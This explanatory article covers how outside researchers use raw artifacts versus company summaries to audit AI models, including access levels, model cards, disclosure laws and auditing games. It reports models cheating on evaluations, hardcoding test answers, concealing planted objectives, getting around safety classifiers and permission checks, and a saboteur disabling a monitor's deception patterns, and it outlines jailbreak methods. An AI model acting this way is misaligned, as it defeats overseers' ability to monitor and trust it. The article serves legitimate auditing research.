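# Raw artifacts and curated summaries in outside research on AI safety

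## What are raw artifacts and curated summaries, and who receives them?

Outside research on AI safety is the study of AI models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. These researchers use raw artifacts and curated summaries. A raw artifact is something a company produces while building or running a model and shares unaltered, such as training data or the record of a test. A curated summary is the company's own account of such material, in which it chooses what to include. The usual examples are model cards and system cards, which companies publish with a model to describe its training, tests and known risks. Risk reports and summaries of training data are also curated summaries.

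OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The card reports in one sentence that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio summarizes tens of thousands of transcripts. Each transcript records one model run step by step, including the model's actions and, where the company shares it, its reasoning. Someone with the transcripts could check which behavior was flagged and look for bad behavior that was missed, but a reader of the card has only the ratio.

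METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much such checking can matter when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at it half the time. METR found a lot of cheating in the runs. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had disclosed "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own card, as quoted by R&D World. But readers could not have learned from that phrase that the cheating might change a score more than twentyfold.

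### The artifacts

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as large files. Whoever holds them can run the model, inspect it and retrain it. Inspection usually means recording the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, which measures how well it separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers can use retraining to test what the model could still do if someone removed its restraints. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a few harmful examples almost entirely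 undid a language model's safety measures.

Training data is the material a model learned from, usually a vast collection from the internet followed by smaller, more carefully chosen sets. A researcher who has the data can search it for data contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which inflates test scores. The researcher can also look for the source of memorized text, which is training text that the model has stored and can reproduce nearly word for word, and for poisoned examples, which an attacker may have planted to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A researcher can't do any of these searches with only the Astra card, where OpenAI describes the data in a single sentence as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

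Logs are computer records of what a system did, such as events, errors, commands and changes to settings. Transcripts are the most important logs for studying behavior. Their most contested part is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. The raw chain of thought is the full text, but users often see only a rewritten summary.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model performed on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% in a setup where it carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between moves. The replays also allowed ARC Prize to describe how Astra played. The model invented a compact algebraic shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves, and in the second setup it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.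 ARC Prize could not see the preserved reasoning itself.

Raw internal test results consist of the prompts, the scoring rules, the model's answer to each item and the grade each answer received. A published score reduces all of this to an average. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems on GitHub, reports the percentage of problems each model solved. Its organizers also publish the predictions, execution logs and step-by-step records behind the scores in a public repository. Item-level results let outsiders answer questions that the percentage leaves open. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test that omits 16 of the 500 problems, which could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points. A change that large is unlikely, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run, so the omitted problems are not all impossible. Errors are much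 harder for outsiders to detect when only the score is published. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's values on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort outside testing by what the tester can reach, with terms borrowed from software security.

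Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more. This is enough for jailbreaking, which means writing prompts meant to trick the model into giving a harmful answer. A successful jailbreak proves that the model has a flaw, but even a hundred failed attempts prove little about its safety, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

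Grey-box access adds some internal information. A common example is log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (pieces of text). A tester can use these to guide an attack, altering a prompt a little at a time and keeping each change that makes the forbidden answer more probable. This works even while the model is still refusing, when the outputs alone would not show whether a change had helped.

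White-box access means access to a model's weights and activations. It also provides gradients, which show how a small change in any input or weight would alter the result, and so let a computer search for attacks far more efficiently. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading those representations are still imperfect.

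Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, internal documents, logs and staff around a model. If auditors learn that an unrepresentative group supplied the training examples, they know which social biases to test for. With the company's own test results, they can spend their limited time on what the company did not test. Casper and colleagues also count a model card as outside-the-box information, though less informative than full documentation of training and testing. So a company can truthfully claim to give outside-the-box access when it has supplied little more than a summary.

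Papers since 2024 have used these labels differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, keep the four names in their table of access. Each of the first three levels includes the one before it, and outside-the-box access is separate. They put the chain of thought under grey-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put it under black-box access. Casper and colleagues classify the ability to fine-tune a model on one's own data as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. Readers therefore can't learn much from a report that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless the evaluator lists the items.

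### Adding information and time

Evaluators need more than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues define access levels that also cover information about the model and time to work. They had in mind the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
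|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, with the raw chain of thought, versions without safety training, and safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), brief statements about internal tests, a description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | All of AL1, plus detailed test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
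| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, and fine-tuning toward any objective | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The paper interprets the Code as setting AL1 as the minimum. AL2 matches the best that companies had already done, at least in part. AL3 goes beyond current practice, because the paper found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. Even the 20 days were ambitious, since the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had about a week.

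More of one dimension generally does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues argue that some backdoors are very hard to find by querying alone, even with full knowledge of the training data, and a large file of documents is of little use to a team that has five days. But better access can partly make up for a lack of time, because log-probabilities let an evaluator estimate from fewer runs how often a model would do something.

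### Who receives what

The public gets the cards and the finished product. Most outside assessments rest on these alone, according to Brundage and colleagues. The product is hard to test because its filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may prevent a tester from collecting enough runs for a reliable result.

Academics have done most of their deeper work on models that anyone can download. An open-weight model comes as weights only, while a fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Researchers can run white-box tests on either, but they can search the training data only if the model is fully open. What they learn sometimes carries over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Findings about a particular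 company's data or test records do not carry over in this way.

Evaluators who have an agreement with a developer get more, on the developer's terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought through an online interface, so the weights stayed with OpenAI. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply it with access and tokens. It has also tested models without company involvement, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

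Government institutes have had some of the deepest access to closed models. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. This was substantial material about safeguards, but it did not include the weights or the training data.

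In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues concluded that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, the chain of thought, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. They knew of exceptions, including pilots in which evaluators saw some reasoning text or interviewed a staff member. This began to change during 2026. METR got access to Sol's raw reasoning, and companies started to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

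### Depth and selection

These arrangements differ in depth (how far into the model and its records an outsider can see) and in who chose the material. Discussions of access often conflate the two. Some of the pilots that Brundage and colleagues describe gave evaluators a fixed set of chain-of-thought examples instead of the model's reasoning for each of their own queries. These examples may be entirely raw, but the evaluator has no way of knowing how typical they are.

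The reverse also happens. ARC Prize ran its own games under its own rules and published whatever the results were, so OpenAI didn't choose them, but ARC Prize couldn't see the model's reasoning. Mixed cases are also common. For example, METR wrote a questionnaire about risk, and OpenAI answered it.

The distinction matters because deeper access does not correct a skewed selection. Researchers can measure the value of depth by experiment, for example in an auditing game, where one team hides a flaw in a model and other teams, with different levels of access, try to find it. But the players in such a game know which model to examine, while a real developer maintains many, including unfinished versions, internal research models, and variants for particular customers. An auditor could have complete white-box access to the flagship product, find it sound, and never learn of a riskier model in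 use elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness."

Their remedies would give the company less control over what auditors see. Auditors would sample logs at random, compare private documents with public ones, and check the company's use of computing power for signs of undisclosed models. If a company refused access without adequate justification, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as established financial auditing standards already provide.

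## What do model cards and other published summaries leave out?

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, test data and performance. They were mainly concerned that average results could hide poor performance on particular groups. In one of their examples, a program wrongly detected smiles in photographs of older men far more often than in photographs of other people. They therefore asked developers to report results separately for each relevant group. They asked for less information about training data because they accepted that companies might be unable to disclose it.

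The cards that leading companies publish in late 2026 can run to more than 200 pages, but they are still thin on training data.

### What a 2026 system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted customers. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, automate AI research or break into computer systems. It also tested how the model handles harmful requests, and whether instructions hidden in outside content could hijack it. The card has nearly fifty pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), about forty on capabilities, and a long assessment of the model's possible welfare.

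Anthropic's card has one paragraph on training data. It describes a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Anthropic names its web crawler and says it removed duplicates and filtered the data, but it names no dataset and gives no quantities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next card, put this part under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary." OpenAI's Astra card has similar proportions, with about a page on data and training together and 27 pages on how well people can monitor the model.

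Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its card. The table lists four of its findings and the material a reader would need to check them.

| Finding in Anthropic's card | Material needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace rare experts | The tasks, the answers and the grade for each answer |
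| It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | The requests, the responses and the rule for calling a response undesirable |
| Its net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the margin of error | Each question, with the answer or refusal to answer |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, where Anthropic had earlier rated it very low | The evidence behind the company's August 2026 risk report, which is public only in redacted form |

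The appendix includes a few raw items, such as the questions Anthropic asked the model in its welfare interviews. Anyone can put these questions to Fable 5.1 and compare the answers. But for the findings in the table, readers have to trust Anthropic's tests and grading.

### Surveys of what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, including 20 on data, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on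 which it reported results.

The individual scores show how the Index separates a disclosure from a vague description. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the Index, covers o3, a 2025 model. OpenAI earned one of the 20 points for data, for naming its crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It got zero on the first indicator, which is for disclosing which of seven methods the developer used to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or having people create it. OpenAI had written that the data included public information from the internet, information accessed through partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate."

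That zero is strict, since OpenAI's sentence points to several of the seven methods. But the wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI trained o3 on users' conversations, work by paid trainers, or both. The sample answer that would have earned the point is only two sentences long and states which methods the developer did not use. The Index also gives credit for some refusals to disclose if the company explains them. For example, a company can earn the point on payment for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid it to reveal the terms.

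OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, uses almost the same sentence for GPT-5.2, but the company's Astra card, from September 2026, no longer lists the three kinds of source.

It is harder to tell whether the industry as a whole has become more secretive. The Index average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could submit their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators per company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

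Releasing weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and appears more favorable to the largest developers. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six a D+ or lower. The ten indicators behind these grades cover matters such as system prompts, incident reporting and positions on regulation, but none concerns training data. Anthropic could therefore lead here while placing in the middle group of the Transparency Index, where the average was 36. The panel also worked largely from model cards, other public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered,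 so it could not see much of what the companies had left out.

Reports on safety tests also have gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 works on AI evaluation to find out what a reader needs to know about a test, then scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports were published between 2023 and early 2025. They did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). The average for access and resources was 0.35, with 13 reports giving no information and none comprehensive. The average for integrity, which covers how a company chose and paid the evaluators, was 0.15, and 17 reports gave no information on it.

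These scores measure only reporting, so a low score doesn't mean the test was bad. A report on unreviewed work could still get full marks for review if it disclosed the lack of review and the reason for it. But if a report omits the testers' level of access, readers can't tell how much weight to give a negative result.

Frontier companies publish hundreds of test results and very little about their training data, while small developers tend to describe how they made a model and omit how well it works. A 2024 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can share models. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card, but those models accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Developers filled in the section on training most often. Only about one card in six had a section on limitations,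 and about as few had one on evaluation.

### Summaries required by law

Three recent laws require companies to publish summaries. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using the European Commission's template. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026.

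Providers use the template to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10% of domains. That is more than Anthropic or OpenAI discloses in the training sections of its cards. Other entries are very coarse. A provider states the amount of text by ticking a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Two companies could tick that box even if one dataset is 10,000 times larger than the other. A provider does not have to list the data it licensed.

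California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, but it can give the number of data points as a range. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

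California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns safety rather than data. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic has responded with a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

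The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 can make a company publish a framework, but it leaves most of the content to the company.

Some of the new disclosures are also not public. Under SB 53, for example, developers send California's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes a wider shift in voluntary commitments and legislation toward disclosure "behind closed doors."

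None of these laws requires a company to publish the data itself or its item-by-item test results. Outsiders can compare companies' data summaries with each other but not with the data. This is a practical problem because searches of some public datasets have found material that contradicted the documentation.

### How an average loses information

Even an honest and complete summary leaves out detail, and sometimes that detail would have changed the conclusion. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 70% on a test of 500 questions. The model may be about equally good on all of them, in which case it would also score about 70% on new questions of the same kind. But half of the test questions may have leaked into its training data. If the model got 90% of those 250 questions right and 50% of the other 250, it would still score 70% on the test (225 + 125 = 350 correct answers), but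 only about 50% on new questions.

In general, if a share *p* of the questions leaked, then:

score = *p* × (accuracy on leaked questions) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy on the rest)

When a company publishes only the score, readers don't know what share of the questions leaked, how accurately the model answered those, or how accurately it answered the rest. Many combinations of these three numbers produce the same score. For example, a model would score 70% if 40% of the questions had leaked and it answered all of those and half of the rest correctly.

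Error bars don't reveal this, because they would be the same in both cases. The usual 95% margin for a score of 70% on 500 questions is about four percentage points either way, but it reflects only the chance variation from drawing those 500 questions from a larger pool.

Someone with the item-by-item results and a list of the leaked questions could tell the two cases apart, because the 40-point gap between the halves is about eleven times its standard error, too large to be chance. The item-by-item results don't identify the leaked questions, so a researcher would also need the training data or a substitute, such as the date each question became public. A company could also measure the overlap itself and publish the results with and without the leaked questions. This is close to one of the Transparency Index's criteria, and no company does it adequately.

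Average safety scores can also hide how failures are distributed. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where hidden instructions try to redirect the model, average resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That leaves about one failure in 480. The average would be the same whether these failures were scattered at random across many kinds of attack or all came from one trick that works nearly every time. An attacker who discovered such a trick could rely on it.

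### How selection misleads

A developer chooses what goes into its summary, and it has reasons to prefer good news, since customers, investors and regulators read these documents. It can mislead them without lying. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the company compares them on 20 tests, with each score as likely to rise as fall by chance. About ten scores will rise. If the company publishes only those ten, every number is true, but the model appears to have improved on every test.

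The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers treat silence as bad news, sellers of all but the worst products have a reason to disclose. This result depends on buyers knowing what the seller could have disclosed. Readers can notice when a model card omits data sources, because they know that every model has some, but not when it omits a test they never knew the company had run.

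Researchers in medicine have made a rare measurement of how much selection can distort a record. In the United States, drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trial they intend to use for approval, and must submit the results even if they are unfavorable. For a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the medical journals.

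| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 antidepressant trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. In the FDA's files, which also covered unpublished trials, 51% were positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, though the drugs still beat placebos in the full set. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had turned them down.

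These numbers can't be transferred to AI, but they show that selective reporting can be severe even in a field with peer review and a strong regulator. Detecting it takes a list of all the trials, drawn up before anyone knew the results. AI developers keep no public register of this kind, so outsiders can't estimate how many unfavorable tests are missing from system cards.

Selection can also affect the questions within a test. For one set of jailbreak tests in the Astra card, OpenAI used prompts from attack programs designed to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse on these prompts, as OpenAI says it expected. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would therefore look safer. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data for Astra. This guards against a model that has only learned particular attacks, but it doesn't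 remove the bias against the older models. A second test gives a better comparison because the attackers adapt to each model's answers as they go. Astra improved on that test too, so the gain is probably real, but its size on the fixed prompts is hard to interpret.

### What summaries do well

Few people could use the raw record. A legislator, a journalist or a customer needs someone to reduce tens of thousands of transcripts to a few pages. Cards also let readers compare companies. Both indexes depend heavily on companies publishing roughly similar documents, and regular readers soon notice differences. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card "a light read" that lacks many things in Anthropic's. Comparing scores over time is less reliable. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so scores in new and old cards should generally not be compared directly.

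Publishing a claim also commits a company to it, because critics can quote it later and SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies now keep change logs in which they admit some mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded that figures in three sections had been labeled with the wrong configuration. OpenAI noted in its log for Astra that it had removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion" from a section on how the model reasons about being graded, so a reader who missed the original at least knows it existed.

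The best argument for summaries is that companies sometimes use them to disclose bad news that nobody else could have found. In its September card, Anthropic disclosed that monitoring of its internal use had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents (further copies that work on part of a task) with permission checks switched off. This happened in Anthropic's private traffic, which outsiders cannot see. The disclosure is credible partly because it is against the company's interest.

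The reassuring parts of the same disclosure deserve more caution. Anthropic reports that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). That would be fewer than 100 cases in a million completions, but it could be almost 100,000 in a billion. Anthropic also reports that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own, and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But in the same summary, it writes that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the failure to find deception somewhat less reassuring.

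## Do auditors find more when they are given more access?

Nobody knows how many flaws a released model has, so real audits provide little evidence about which kinds of access help auditors find them. Researchers instead study this with auditing games, where they know the flaw because they planted it. In the games since 2025, more access often helped, but the benefit depended on where the evidence of the flaw was and whether the auditors could use it.

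### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second AI, the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.

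The red team, which hid the flaw, trained the model on AI-written documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and even new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviors had only one thing in common, which was that reward models supposedly rated them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained the model never to admit this objective.

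Four teams of auditors, who knew none of this, began with an open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic then told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and what other behaviors had the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the behaviors to mistakes in reward models and list all 52.

The three teams with access to the weights and a sample of the training data won. The fourth team lost. It had no training data and could only query the model through an online interface, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

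Conversation alone gave the auditors some clues. The model put chocolate in sushi and explained that it added depth of flavor. When auditors began the model's answer with a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid the topic of reward models. But the winning teams made their breakthrough by finding the very small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

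The best team succeeded with one researcher in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to reward-model mistakes. The training passages that activated this feature most strongly were the incriminating documents.

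Anthropic later got the same result without white-box access. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the documents just as well from the same sentence. Access to the training data alone would therefore have been enough for this discovery.

The model's internals were more useful than a search of the training data for explaining a particular behavior. Searching the data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward-model mistakes. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

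### How much four teams can prove

The game shows that auditors with the right materials can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but it is much weaker evidence about which materials they need. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed for some other reason, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data. That team also lacked the weights, so the effect of the data can't be separated from the effect of the weights. The teams may have differed in skill too. Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

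AI agents can repeat an auditing game many times, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Semantic search and the tools for studying internals were both key to winning. This supports the human result with many more attempts, although Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. Access didn't guarantee success, since a single agent usually lost despite having the kinds of material with which three human teams had won.

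In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flawed model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and published the weights and training data. Their version was even harder to expose through conversation than the original. An automated interrogator almost never got it to confess, even when the researchers told the interrogator the secret.

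They also tried two indirect methods that had worked on the original model. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation had exposed information about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. On the replication, 100 attempts with each method produced almost no leaks, though the second method would have produced about eleven at the original rate.

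The replication's internals looked more promising. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a mistake, for example by needlessly quoting a country's population or urging users to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone else find the answer.

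### Many flaws and many tools

A single planted flaw may happen to suit a particular tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviors for *AuditBench*. Some behaviors are conspicuous, such as flattering the user in every conversation. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

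Each behavior comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either documents that describe it or sample conversations that demonstrate it, and they used either a more or a less effective method to train the model not to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent that could always chat with the model. The researchers gave it additional tools and ran each combination 16 times per model. The black-box tools included ways to write the opening of the model's answer, to have the model write the user's messages, and to have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Some black-box tools also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results.

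Scaffolded black-box tools worked best overall, though white-box tools helped with some behaviors. One model is skeptical of AI regulation only when a user brings up specific legislation.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 of 16 |
| Chat and a sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 |
| Chat and an activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Chat and scaffolded answer openings | 15 of 16 |
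| Chat and scaffolded text continuation | 15 of 16 |

White-box access worked much better than chat here, but well-designed black-box tools worked as well or slightly better. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favors Anthropic researchers. The scaffolded tool that has the model write the user's messages exposed the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had featured such people. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies.

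How the researchers trained the model affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

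### Why good evidence did not always lead to a find

The agent often failed even though a tool could produce the evidence it needed. *AuditBench* offers three explanations.

The agent underused effective tools. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviors in document-trained models, but the agent found those behaviors in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. Much of the benefit of scaffolding came from making the agent try many different prompts.

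Other tools distracted the agent. One was steering, which alters a model's activations to make it more honest. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, steering lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points.

The agent also failed to recognize what it had found. One model, when given impossible programming problems, writes code that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

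Summaries could also distract agents. Petri is an automated testing program that holds many conversations with a model and summarizes the results. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. They found some behaviors that Petri had detected but missed others that they would normally have found. In one case, the summaries described the planted behavior, a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

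AuditBench compares ways of studying a finished model and never gives the agent any training data, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's earlier auditing game. More capable agents may also make better use of the same tools.

### A summary that missed two saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared a summary directly with the transcripts behind it. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. Anthropic's in-house version of Petri then tested the models as it would before a release, generating about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. It also produced average scores and a summary report for each model.

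The averages and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who also read the transcripts with the most alarming scores classified all five models correctly within two hours. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and did so by removing the patterns the monitor used to detect deception.

The program had given almost all of these transcripts suitably bad scores, but averaging hid them. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for misbehavior and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.07, which is hard to distinguish from a harmless model's. The problem was worse in this game because the benign models also misbehaved fairly often. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their averages alone if they had been compared with one of Anthropic's released models.

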